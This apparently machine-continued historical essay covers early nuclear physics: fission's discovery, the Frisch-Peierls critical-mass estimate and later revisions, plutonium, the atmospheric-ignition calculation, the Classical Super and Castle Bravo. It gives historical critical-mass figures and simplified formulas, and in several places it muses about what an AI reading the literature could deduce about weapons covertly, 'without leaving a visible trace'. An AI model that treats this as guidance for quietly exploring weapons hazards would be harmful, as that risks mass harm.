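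In Berlin, Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann and Lise Meitner had identified at least nine decays by 1937. In July 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris reported a substance that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but nobody could believe that a nucleus had lost 35 protons at once. That autumn Hahn and Strassmann found what they took to be radium. Meitner, who was of Jewish origin and had fled to Sweden, doubted the result and urged them to test more thoroughly. In December they showed that the substance was barium, element 56.

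Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the result with great reluctance in January 1939, writing that it went against all previous experience in nuclear physics and that a series of strange coincidences might have misled them. Their paper, whose English title begins *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals*, still refers to elements 93 to 96 as established discoveries. The decisive evidence came from benchtop chemistry that outsiders would not have noticed.

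### Three weeks of theory

Meitner spent Christmas in a Swedish village with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch. They pictured the uranium nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by surface tension and pushed apart by the electrical repulsion between its protons. The net tension weakens as the number of protons grows, and they estimated that it would vanish at around 100. Uranium has 92, so a captured neutron might set the drop wobbling until it stretched, narrowed in the middle and broke in two.

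Meitner and Frisch also calculated that each split nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with about 4 electronvolts from burning one atom of carbon. Frisch returned to Copenhagen on 1 January and looked for the fragments with an ionisation chamber, a simple device that produces an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through it. The pulses were enormous. By 16 January he had submitted a paper on the experiment and another, with Meitner, on the theory. According to Pearson, when Frisch told Bohr, Bohr exclaimed that they had all been idiots.

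Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler then worked out the theory in detail, and it made good predictions. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, but about one atom in 140 is the lighter uranium-235. Bohr and Wheeler concluded that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and that splitting uranium-238 takes a neutron of about 1 MeV. John Dunning at Columbia University confirmed the first point in 1940 with a tiny separated sample, and a group at Wisconsin later measured the threshold for uranium-238 at 1.0 MeV.

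Whether Szilard's chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. With fewer than one on average, the reaction would die out. Physicists could not calculate the number from theory. Four groups, one of which included Szilard, estimated it in 1939 and 1940, and their values ranged from 2.2 to 3.5. In *Enrico Fermi and Uranium Fission*, Hahn recalled that the outlook for nuclear energy changed with the news that fission had been shown to release neutrons.

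### Six hundred grams

In 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, published a formula for critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but he did not put any numbers into it. Frisch had also moved to Birmingham. Early in 1940 he asked Peierls what would happen if they considered only uranium-235, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), a popular account.

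To calculate the critical mass of uranium-235, Frisch and Peierls needed its fission cross section for fast neutrons. A cross section measures how likely a nuclear reaction is when particles meet, and is expressed as an area in units called barns. They assumed a cross section of 10 barns and calculated a critical mass of 0.6 kilograms, about the size of a golf ball, whereas the correct figure is 46 kilograms.

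Mark Chadwick of Los Alamos (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the mistake mainly to the cross section, which is actually about 1.2 barns. Frisch and Peierls seem to have relied on a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns, but that figure covered all collisions between neutrons and natural uranium, most of which do not cause fission.

An error of about eight times in the cross section became an error of nearly eighty times in the mass. A neutron released inside a ball of uranium-235 may split another nucleus, or it may escape through the surface. The ball is critical when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. If the cross section is smaller, neutrons travel further before they split anything, so the ball has to be wider to catch them. In the simplest version of the theory, the critical radius r and the critical mass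 M follow

r ∝ 1 / √( σ_f × σ_t × (ν − 1) )

M ∝ r³

where σ_f is the fission cross section, σ_t covers all the collisions that absorb a neutron or turn it aside, ν is the number of neutrons per fission, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Cutting σ_f to an eighth makes the radius 2.8 times larger. The mass grows with the cube of the radius, so it rises about 23 times.

The simple formula is inaccurate for a ball only a few collisions wide, and correcting for this makes the change in the result even larger. Mark Chadwick puts Frisch and Peierls's numbers into the more exact formula that Los Alamos used and gets 0.44 kilograms, close to their own answer. Changing only the fission cross section to today's value raises the result to about 70 kilograms. Correcting their other numbers as well lowers it to 55 kilograms.

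In 1940 the obstacle was an unmeasured quantity. The theory was much better than the data. With modern values throughout, the short formula comes within about 20 per cent of the 46 kilograms that the best computer simulation gives, and the formula's simplifications account for the remaining gap.

Frisch and Peierls could have come closer to the true fission cross section by reading more carefully. Merle Tuve in Washington had measured fission in natural uranium below the uranium-238 threshold, and his result appeared in the 1939 paper by Bohr and Wheeler, which Frisch and Peierls knew. That result implies a cross section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. Bohr had also argued that the cross section for fast neutrons should not exceed the cross-sectional area of the nucleus, which is about 1.7 barns. The true value lies between the two. But in the Los Alamos formula, with reasonable values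 for the other numbers, 0.4 barns gives a critical mass of around 750 kilograms and 1.7 barns gives around 40 kilograms. A committee that heard "750 kilograms" might well have dropped the idea, and it could not have learned from published work which end of the range was closer to the true value.

Frisch and Peierls's memorandum of March 1940 was still remarkable work for one office. Britain classed both men as enemy aliens and kept them away from radar, but let them do nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive. The calculation left no visible trace. Its mistaken figure of 600 grams may have helped the memorandum, since a bomb that needs so little rare material sounds far more practical than one that needs 46 kilograms.

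### What it took to replace the guess

The British government set up the MAUD committee to study the memorandum, and James Chadwick was one of its members. He remembered Tuve's measurement and saw that 10 barns was far too high. He also suspected that Tuve's value was too low, because it was much smaller than the size of the nucleus. He was right on both counts, but he could not find the correct value by theory alone. He started an experimental programme at Liverpool, which had a cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles in a spiral), and Frisch joined him there.

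Before moving, Frisch and a colleague in Birmingham had measured 2.3 barns with a radioactive neutron source. The Liverpool team, still using natural uranium, found 2.1 barns for slower neutrons and 1.5 for faster ones. The modern values are 1.2 and 1.1. In late 1940 Egon Bretscher in Cambridge could show only that the value at a higher energy was below 2.8 barns, and he concluded that a better measurement required uranium enriched in uranium-235. The project would need industrial plants to produce that material. A sample enriched to 15 per cent reached Liverpool from California in December 1942.

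In 1941 the MAUD committee estimated that the critical mass of uranium-235 was most likely 9 kilograms, with 43 kilograms as a pessimistic figure. That November an American committee gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms. Yet James Chadwick told visiting American scientists that, given pure uranium-235, there was a 99 per cent chance of producing an explosion. These estimates are compatible because Chadwick was judging whether a bomb was possible, while the critical mass determined how much uranium-235 the project would have to separate, and therefore how large a factory it needed.

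When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its physicists took apart four accelerators at three universities and rebuilt them in New Mexico, where all four were running by July. At first they had to work with samples of a few millionths of a gram. Uncertainties in the fission cross section had been 25 to 50 per cent or more, and by 1945 they were often 5 to 10 per cent. The uncertainty in the number of neutrons per fission fell from at least 15 per cent to a few per cent.

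The table gives the numbers behind successive estimates of the critical mass of uranium-235, as Mark Chadwick reconstructs them.

| Estimate | Fission cross section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| MAUD, most likely, 1941 | 2 | 3.0 | 9 |
| MAUD, pessimistic, 1941 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| Los Alamos, 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 |
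| Los Alamos, 1945 | 1.34 | 2.4 | 66 |
| Modern value | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

The 1943 estimate looks as good as the 1945 one only because of luck. Its cross section was too high, which lowered the estimated mass, and its neutron number was too low, which raised it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, also seems to have made an arithmetic error, since his inputs give 77 kilograms. Given what anyone knew in 1943, the true mass could have been anywhere from about 27 to 270 kilograms. Better theory did help somewhat, since a cruder method gave 200 kilograms from the same inputs.

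Most of the early measurements of the cross section were too high, because neutrons bounced off surrounding material, lost energy and then caused extra fissions in the sample. Somebody who averaged all the published results would therefore have become more confident without getting much closer to the truth. In 1944 one Los Alamos group thought it knew the cross section to within 5 to 10 per cent over a wide range of energies, but its values at the lower energies were as much as 61 per cent too high.

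The critical mass calculated in 1945 was still 43 per cent above the modern value. At about that time, kilograms of enriched uranium began to arrive, so physicists could study the chain reaction directly in amounts too small to sustain it. Extrapolating from those experiments gave a critical mass of 50.8 kilograms, only 9 per cent too high. By then the project employed well over 100,000 people.

### Plutonium on paper

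Theory did better with plutonium, element 94, which hardly occurs in nature. Several people saw its value for a weapon in 1940 or 1941, before chemists had made more than traces of it. Chemists at Berkeley first produced it in December 1940. Joseph Rotblat raised the idea of using it in a weapon in Liverpool around June 1940, and Louis Turner at Princeton and Bretscher and Norman Feather in Cambridge had the same idea that year. In Germany, Carl von Weizsäcker made a similar suggestion about neptunium, element 93, in July 1940, and Fritz Houtermans suggested plutonium in 1941.

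They could see it because Bohr and Wheeler had explained why uranium-235 splits so easily. It has an odd number of neutrons, so a captured neutron pairs with the odd one and releases extra energy. Plutonium-239 also has an odd number of neutrons, and its two additional protons make the nucleus less stable. Known reactions also showed how to make it. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, and two ordinary decays turn that into plutonium-239. *Maria Goeppert Mayer's Theoretical Work on Rare-Earth and Transuranic Elements* (2008) notes that Meitner and Frisch had already suggested the first of these decays at the end of their 1939 paper.

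In December 1940 Bretscher and Feather reported that plutonium would probably have a smaller critical radius than uranium-235, and that chemists could separate it from uranium, which is much easier than separating two forms of the same element. They were right about both. The prediction was an uncomputed consequence of laws and data already in print. People in three countries reached it independently, which suggests that it was not very hard to find. Any capable AI with the same journals would presumably have found it too.

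Their prediction was only qualitative, though. In early 1943 physicists at Los Alamos assumed that plutonium had a fission cross section of 3 barns (the true value is about 1.9), and they used uranium's figure for the number of neutrons released per fission. Measuring that number for plutonium was the new laboratory's first nuclear experiment. Robert Wilson, who led one of the groups, thought that anyone about to spend a billion dollars should be sure of it first.

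In 1944 Segrè, now at Los Alamos, found that plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously at five times the expected rate, because it contained more of another form, plutonium-240. Nobody had predicted this in time, and the laboratory had to abandon its planned bomb design because the extra neutrons this released would have set the bomb off too early. No such sample had been available to measure until reactors made plutonium in some quantity.

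### Could somebody have predicted fission in 1935?

Plutonium was easy to foresee once people understood fission. It is harder to say whether a much better theorist could have foreseen fission itself from only what was in print by about 1935.

Physicists could have calculated the energy released by nuclear fission before fission was discovered. By 1936 von Weizsäcker, Hans Bethe and Robert Bacher had refined the liquid-drop picture into a formula for the masses of nuclei, and Pearson writes that Werner Heisenberg had established its main features in 1933. Each particle in a medium-weight nucleus is bound about 0.85 MeV more tightly than in uranium, and uranium has well over 200 particles, so splitting a uranium nucleus should release about 200 MeV. *A New Radioactive Decay Mode, True Ternary Fission* (2020) argues on these grounds that physicists could have calculated this many years earlier.

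One could also use the same formula to suggest that a chain reaction might be possible, because heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do. Uranium-238 has 146 neutrons. The heaviest stable forms of barium and krypton, which together have as many protons as uranium, have only 132 neutrons between them. The fragments must lose the surplus somehow, and some of it might come out as free neutrons, which was very nearly what Szilard was looking for.

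In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi should have compared his unidentified substance with all the known elements, and suggested that heavy nuclei hit by neutrons might "break into several large fragments". Fermi knew of her paper and did nothing about it. Szilard apparently never saw it, because few physicists read the journal, and Pearson is sure that Szilard would have pursued the idea if he had. An AI that had read both Noddack's paper and Szilard's patent could have quickly connected the two.

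But a reaction that would release energy does not necessarily happen. A book would release energy if it burned, but it can sit on a shelf for centuries. Gamow's theory seemed to show that the barrier to fission was impossibly high, and Noddack offered no mechanism for getting past it. According to *A brief history of the "Delayed" discovery of nuclear fission*, even she didn't take the idea seriously. Her suggestion also wasn't pure theory, because it came from Fermi's puzzling measurements.

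Gamow got part of an answer only in 1936, when Bohr proposed that a captured neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus. Bohr based this on new measurements showing that the absorption of slow neutrons rises and falls sharply with tiny changes in their energy. He and Fritz Kalckar then studied vibrations of the nucleus, but treated it as an elastic solid rather than a liquid.

Katharine Way, Wheeler's first doctoral student, came even closer in 1938. She used the liquid-drop model to study spinning nuclei and found that the equations had no solution for a highly charged nucleus that spun fast enough. In hindsight, the missing solution meant that the nucleus was splitting. Wheeler wrote in his 1998 autobiography, "Had we followed her lead, we might have thought of fission." Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way* (2025) argues that this is too strong. The model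 was approximate and gave the wrong values for the magnetism of nuclei, so Way and Wheeler had good reason to think that it had broken down. Wheeler himself gave that explanation in 1977. A calculation may fail because of a new effect or only because the model is bad, and it often takes an experiment to tell which.

Experiments had already produced evidence of fission several times, but researchers had missed or dismissed it. Fermi once set up nearly the same apparatus that Frisch used in 1939, but he was looking for alpha particles and wrapped the uranium in thin aluminium foil, which stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses and blamed their electronics. In 1936 Strassmann told Meitner that he had found signs of barium, and she replied, "Leave that to us physicists, and throw your results in the garbage can." Such results are seldom published, so even a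 perfect reader of the 1935 or 1936 literature would have missed some of the best evidence.

Sime's point about the chemists suggests how many assumptions such a reader would have had to question. Pearson, replying to Sime in the same magazine, doubts that a correct periodic table would have changed Fermi's mind, because Fermi also ignored the warning that he had found too many half-lives. A system with no reputation to protect might have abandoned the new-element theory more readily. It could have noticed that the theory needed more and more special assumptions, and that most of them would be unnecessary if the nucleus had split.

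So a much better theorist in 1935 could probably have conceived of fission and given it perhaps a one in ten chance or better of being real, though this is a guess. The same theorist could have proposed Frisch's test, which Pearson says was no harder to perform in 1935 than in 1939. It required uranium, a neutron source and an ionisation chamber, which a number of physics laboratories already had. The test would have shown in an afternoon whether uranium splits, and nobody outside the room would have noticed. But the theorist could not have worked out from theory alone whether each fission released one neutron or three, or the cross section of uranium-235, an isotope that Arthur Dempster discovered only that year.

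## Igniting the atmosphere and Castle Bravo: two thermonuclear calculations

The physicists of the Manhattan Project had to work out whether a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The only full test was the explosion itself. They correctly concluded by calculation that it would not, before anyone had measured the reaction they feared. In 1954 Los Alamos physicists calculated the power of a hydrogen bomb with a new kind of fuel. The explosion, a test called Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected, and its fallout injured people more than a hundred miles away.

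Both calculations were about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast. In a bomb, this requires a temperature of many millions of degrees.

### The worry of 1942

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the nearby nitrogen fuse, the energy might heat the next layer of air until that fused too, and so on around the planet.

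Oppenheimer took the train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton later said they had worried about the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. Wiescher and Langanke write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that the two men concluded experiments would be needed to rule out a runaway reaction.

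Without waiting for experiments, Hans Bethe estimated how often two nitrogen nuclei would get through their mutual repulsion, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalls that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. When Horgan asked whether he had thought about the danger at the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945, Bethe replied that he had worried only that the bomb might fizzle. Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

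In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million that it would ignite the atmosphere. Other versions of the story give three in a million. Bethe answered that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance whatever. The surviving calculation compares two rates of energy flow and does not include a probability.

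### Exaggerating the danger

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up that calculation in a secret Los Alamos report in August 1946. Their main measure was the safety factor, the ratio of the energy hot air loses to the energy it gains from fusion. The reaction dies out if this ratio is above 1.

They had no measured cross section for collisions between nitrogen nuclei. They therefore adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure, and made these assumptions:

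- Every reaction releases 17.7 MeV, the energy of the most dangerous likely reaction.
- Two nuclei react whenever they touch, which gives a cross section of about 2 barns. In one version of the calculation this holds even for slow nuclei, which in reality would repel each other before they touched.
- The fragments leave all their energy where they were produced, so none of it escapes.

The energy that fusion gives to each nitrogen nucleus per second is then

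gain = ½ × N × σ × v × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per reaction. The half is there because two nuclei share each reaction. Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and at a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees, v is about 6 per cent of the speed of light. With the report's other numbers:

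gain = ½ × (4 × 10¹⁹) × (2 × 10⁻²⁴) × (1.9 × 10⁹) × 17.7 ≈ 1.3 million MeV per second

The air loses energy because hot nuclei heat the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air this hot is so transparent to the X-rays that they carry the energy away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found that this loss was larger than the gain at every temperature they considered. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, where the loss would be roughly 2.1 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

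No bomb could produce the conditions in which that apparently thin margin applied. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air in a real nuclear explosion at a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times too low. Air at the dangerous temperature would also have to fill a large enough space, or the fragments would fly out into cold air. The report puts the required volume at more than 1,000 cubic metres. Heating the nuclei in that much air to 10 MeV would take over 20 megatons of energy, a thousand times the yield of the Trinity bomb, even if all of it went into the nuclei. In a region that large, many X-rays would also hit hot electrons on their way out and carry off more energy, which raises the safety factor.

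The three physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible in their summary, but they were more careful on the last page. There they wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen burning to spread, though some more complicated kind of burning remained a distant possibility. Even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactivity. They recommended further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

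### When a limit can replace a measurement

Frisch and Peierls had also lacked a measured cross section when they calculated the critical mass of uranium-235, and the value they guessed made their answer nearly eighty times too small. Why could the ignition calculation do without that measurement?

Frisch and Peierls needed the value of the critical mass, so any error in the cross section directly affected their answer. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only needed to know whether the safety factor was above or below 1. Suppose such a calculated ratio might be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If it is 100, the true ratio lies between 50 and 200, well above 1. If it is 1.6, the true ratio lies between 0.8 and 3.2, so it could be below 1.

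However, the report reached 1.6 by setting the uncertain inputs at their dangerous ends rather than at their best estimates, so the likely corrections would all lower the calculated risk of ignition. Some evidence supported this, since the measured cross sections for nitrogen's reactions with neutrons and alpha particles peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

A worst case is useful only if nothing worse can happen, and a nucleus's cross section can be larger than its physical area. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) gives a cross section of 938 barns for lithium-6 hit by slow neutrons, thousands of times the area of the nucleus. In quantum mechanics particles behave like waves, and a slow, light particle has a long wavelength, so it can interact with a nucleus it would otherwise miss. Nitrogen nuclei at 10 MeV are heavy and fast, and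 their wavelength is shorter than the width of the nucleus. Assuming 2 barns was therefore reasonable for them, but it would have been badly wrong for some other reactions.

One of those was the fusion of deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen. In *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries*, Chadwick, Hale and colleagues (2023) recount how physicists at Purdue University measured this reaction in 1943 and found such a large cross section that Bethe at first did not believe them. Measurements at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 showed that, at the energies that matter for a bomb, it was a hundred times as large as the cross section for two deuterium nuclei. It is so large because the combined nucleus happens to have an excited state at 16.84 MeV, very close to the 16.79 MeV that a deuterium and a tritium nucleus bring in when they meet at low speed. Chadwick and colleagues think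 nobody could have predicted this before the measurements.

A hint had been in print since 1938, though. Arthur Ruhlig at the University of Michigan mentioned at the end of a short paper that he had seen unusually energetic neutrons. He suggested that they came from deuterium reacting with tritium, and that this reaction was "exceedingly probable". Chadwick and colleagues found no later paper that cited him for it. They suspect that Konopinski remembered the paper when he proposed tritium as a fuel at Berkeley in 1942. Modern calculations suggest that Ruhlig's signal was at least a hundred times too strong for the process he described, so he was right about the reaction partly by luck. An AI that had read every published paper would have found his remark, but could not have known how far to trust it.

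The same method can also confirm a hazard. Somebody who suspects that a reaction can sustain itself can set every uncertain input to the value that makes the reaction as weak as the evidence allows. If the gain is still larger than the loss, the danger is probably real, unless the calculation has left something out. An AI could sort through many imagined hazards this way without leaving a visible trace, discarding those that fail even under assumptions that favor the reaction and keeping those that survive assumptions that weaken it. But when an unmeasured cross section could be a hundred times larger or smaller, many candidates would pass the first test and fail the second, and those would need laboratory measurements.

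### The measurement, and what it left open

Physicists made the missing nitrogen measurement while the United States was developing the hydrogen bomb. According to Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, the physicist Alexander Zucker arrived there in August 1950 and soon built a source of nitrogen ions. He and his colleagues then spent about nine months fitting a 63-inch cyclotron into the magnet of a machine that had separated uranium during the war. Zucker and Harry Reynolds used it to measure the reaction and concluded that its cross section was too small to make ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke confirm that the measured values were below those assumed in 1946.

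They add that, for security reasons, nobody directly told Zucker and the other experimenters why anyone wanted the data. The apparatus was large and needed a skilled team, but even its operators could take the work for ordinary nuclear physics. The apparatus was also inside a secret plant, where one more big machine would hardly stand out.

This measurement replaced the most doubtful number in the calculation, but it could not resolve an objection from Percy Bridgman, an expert on high-pressure physics. In early 1946 the US Navy was preparing nuclear tests in the Pacific, one of them underwater, and Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he worried that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in wholly new territory. He thought there was a very weak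 case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe.

Bridgman worried about model error, a wrong or missing assumption in the calculation. Exaggerating each known danger does not protect against a process nobody has thought of. Teller had conceded something similar in a letter to Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air, and that the risk had been greater at Trinity because physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts. Each test that passed without disaster shortened the extrapolation, including the largest, a 50-megaton Soviet explosion in 1961.

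In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the question and asked for somebody to repeat the calculation on a modern computer. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory published a new study in 1979 of the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could spread through an atmosphere or an ocean. They found that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain one "under any circumstances". An ocean could burn if it had twenty times as much deuterium, or about one deuterium atom for every 300 hydrogen atoms instead of one for every 6,000. Even then, igniting it would take about 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded.

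This result is more reassuring than the safety factor of 1946 because it shows how far the real ocean is from the nearest dangerous case. The calculation would have to be off by a very large amount for the real ocean to be dangerous. It could still be wrong if some unknown law allowed another kind of burning, but by 1979 hundreds of nuclear explosions had shown no sign of one.

### An energy balance too close to call

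Soviet and American physicists both tried to calculate whether one design for a hydrogen bomb would work, and the margin between working and failing was almost nil. The idea, which Fermi suggested to Teller in 1941, was a long tube of liquid deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. If fusion released more energy than escaped through the sides, the burning would travel along the tube, and a longer tube would make a bigger explosion, without limit. The Americans called the design the Classical Super, and the Soviets nicknamed it the Tube.

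Ioffe (2012), in *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory*, describes the Soviet work, in which he took part as a young physicist. As in the burning atmosphere, energy was lost mainly through X-rays and gamma rays from fast electrons. These rays gained energy when they hit other hot electrons, which made the loss larger. From 1949 a group under Yakov Zeldovich calculated the energy balance and found that gain and loss were equal. But their calculation of the extra loss from the collisions with hot electrons was accurate only to a factor of 1.5 or even 2, partly because they had averaged over angles that mattered. The true gain could have been well above or below the loss.

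In 1951 another theorist, Isaak Pomeranchuk, who was stuck at the secret weapons centre and wanted to return to Moscow, offered to have his group there reduce the error to about 10 per cent. Ioffe was the only physicist who worked on the problem full time. He derived more exact formulas, and forty women in Leningrad did the arithmetic on electromechanical calculators. Zeldovich's group calculated how the hot material moved. Ioffe's group used those results to calculate the energy loss at each point, then sent the losses back to Zeldovich's group for the next round. After seven rounds the numbers stopped changing. For every unit of energy that fusion released, 1.2 units left the tube, so the bomb could not work.

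Because the result was so close to 1, the physicists also had to check small effects they had left out. The most worrying was polarisation, the direction in which the radiation's waves vibrate. Ioffe found that it changed the loss by only a few per cent, and probably increased it. Teller's group reached the same conclusion independently, although Ioffe suspects that the Soviet project began with an idea obtained by spies.

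The Tube is a good example of an uncomputed consequence. The first calculation was inconclusive, but a better one could settle the question without new experiments on the tube itself. The better calculation took a great deal of human labour in the early 1950s, but a modern computer could do the arithmetic very quickly. An AI that found a balance of exactly zero would have good reason to keep calculating. It would still need measured cross sections for deuterium, and these would have to be accurate because the margin was only 20 per cent.

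Theorists had been much more hopeful about such weapons in 1942. After the Berkeley meeting, Oppenheimer's group reported that "there is one method that can be guaranteed to work". Bethe recalled that they thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite, but later found it very difficult. The same people who made this mistake correctly concluded, also in the summer of 1942, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the air.

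### Fifteen megatons instead of six

The device in the first American hydrogen bomb test, Ivy Mike in 1952, used liquid deuterium and was far too bulky for an aircraft to carry. Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954, tested a solid fuel called lithium deuteride. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the highest predicted yield as 6 megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory gives a prediction of 6 to 7. The bomb released 15 megatons, about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

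The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the bomb's lithium. Forty per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and the tritium then fuses with deuterium. The designers supposedly treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert, but a fast enough neutron can split it into tritium, helium and a free neutron. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dangers of particle colliders, repeats this explanation but garbles the lithium-7 reaction. It also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord and his colleagues Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg use Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling.

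If that explanation is right, it matters whether the lithium-7 reaction was unmeasured, mismeasured or ignored. Before Bravo it was mostly unmeasured. Bates and Chadwick, who both work at Los Alamos, went through the early records and found that few laboratories had a source of fast enough neutrons, and that physicists took little interest in the details of the reaction at these energies until 1953. The first openly published paper to report tritium from the reaction appeared on the day of the Bravo test. It gave a cross section of 0.05 barns for one part of the process, about a seventh of the modern value for the whole process.

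The lithium-7 reaction was within reach of theory, however. Bates and Chadwick point out that physicists already knew enough about the excited states of lithium-7 to expect it to produce tritium. By July 1954, four months after the test, R. G. Thomas at Los Alamos had estimated the cross section at 0.325 ± 0.075 barns, mostly from measurements that physicists had already made for other reasons. A direct measurement later that year gave about 0.3 barns, and the modern value is 0.302. Someone with a reason to look could probably have done much of Thomas's analysis before the test.

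But Bates and Chadwick call the lithium-7 explanation "false". When they ran Bravo through modern Los Alamos computer codes, the lithium-7 reactions did not add very much to the yield. A colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. They agree that the early treatment of lithium-7 was crude, but say it cannot account for a prediction that was too low by a factor of two. They suspect some other fault, perhaps in the equations of state, which describe how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure. Few records survive of how the designers resolved the discrepancy, and the real reason for the low prediction may never be fully understood.

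This is strong evidence, since few other people can run the actual design through a tested code, but it isn't quite conclusive, because the detailed calculations are in a Los Alamos report that outsiders apparently cannot read. Wellerstein had already doubted that the designers simply forgot lithium-7, because well before Bravo they were planning a test that depended on it. That test, Castle Romeo, also yielded more than the designers expected. It produced 11 megatons, about three times their prediction. Romeo's fuel was natural lithium, which is more than 92 per cent lithium-7, so the old explanation may still be partly right for that test.

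Bravo therefore shows an error in the model, but nobody can say for certain which gap in knowledge caused it. If it was the equations of state, the designers lacked a measurement that was hard to get, because in 1954 hardly anything except a nuclear explosion could produce the necessary conditions. The designers included some of the world's best physicists and had the data from Ivy Mike, but their prediction was still wrong. Seventy years later, specialists with far better computers can reproduce the explosion more accurately but still cannot identify the original mistake.

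### The fallout

The higher yield was only one cause of the disaster. Two-thirds of Bravo's energy came from fission, which leaves radioactive fragments, and the bomb exploded on the surface of a coral reef. Wellerstein explains that coral is about the worst possible ground for such an explosion because it shatters easily into particles heavy enough to fall back before much of their radioactivity has died away.

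About five hours after the explosion, a radioactive powder began to fall on Rongelap atoll. Many people took it for snow, and some played in it and ate it, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The fallout covered about 7,000 square miles and overexposed an estimated 665 Marshall Islanders to radiation. Evacuation came too late for many of them, and islanders had health problems for years afterwards. The fallout also reached the Lucky Dragon No. 5, a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles east of the test, and one of its 23 crew members died.

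The planners had already seen a similar explosion, Ivy Mike, in 1952. It had also contaminated a wide area, but the wind carried its fallout over open sea, and the monitoring stations seem to have been only on islands. Many planners concluded that Mike had produced very little fallout. They had misread an experiment, and more theory about fusion would not have corrected the error. An AI that relied on the written record in 1953 would have found the same misleading data, although it might have asked where the monitors had been.

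The fallout also revealed secrets. Public anger forced the United States to admit that it had a hydrogen bomb, and samples from the fishing boat helped Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, work out in outline how the weapon released its energy. Wellerstein calls Rotblat's published account "pretty good for 1955". A secret programme that misjudges a test may leave much more visible evidence than it planned for.

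### One right and one wrong

Ord has remarked that, of two major thermonuclear calculations, physicists got one right and one wrong. As a statistic, this says very little. Suppose that before looking at the record, someone considers every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. After one success and one failure, the best guess is 50 per cent, but the range that contains the true rate with 95 per cent probability runs from about 9 to 91 per cent. The sample is also biased, because if physicists had been wrong about the atmosphere, nobody would be left to count the case. (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg have a formula for how the chance of a flawed argument affects a risk estimate.)

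Other calculations count too. The hopes for deuterium in 1942 were wrong. The verdict on the Tube was probably right, but nobody built one to check. Ioffe describes a later success, from 1955, when he calculated that a rebuilt research reactor in Moscow would start once the heavy water in it was 150 centimetres deep, with an error of at most 5 centimetres. The water rose past that level and the reactor did not start. He checked his work overnight, found no mistake and told the director so. An engineer then discovered that the workers had mounted the uranium 20 centimetres too high. Ioffe could be so confident because his materials were well measured and an earlier reactor had already matched the theory.

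Bravo's designers had no such earlier case, because nobody in the United States had exploded that fuel before. They also needed to estimate the actual yield, so they could not guard against error by exaggerating every assumption in the same direction. If safety had been their only goal, they could have planned for a yield several times their best estimate and for the worst winds.

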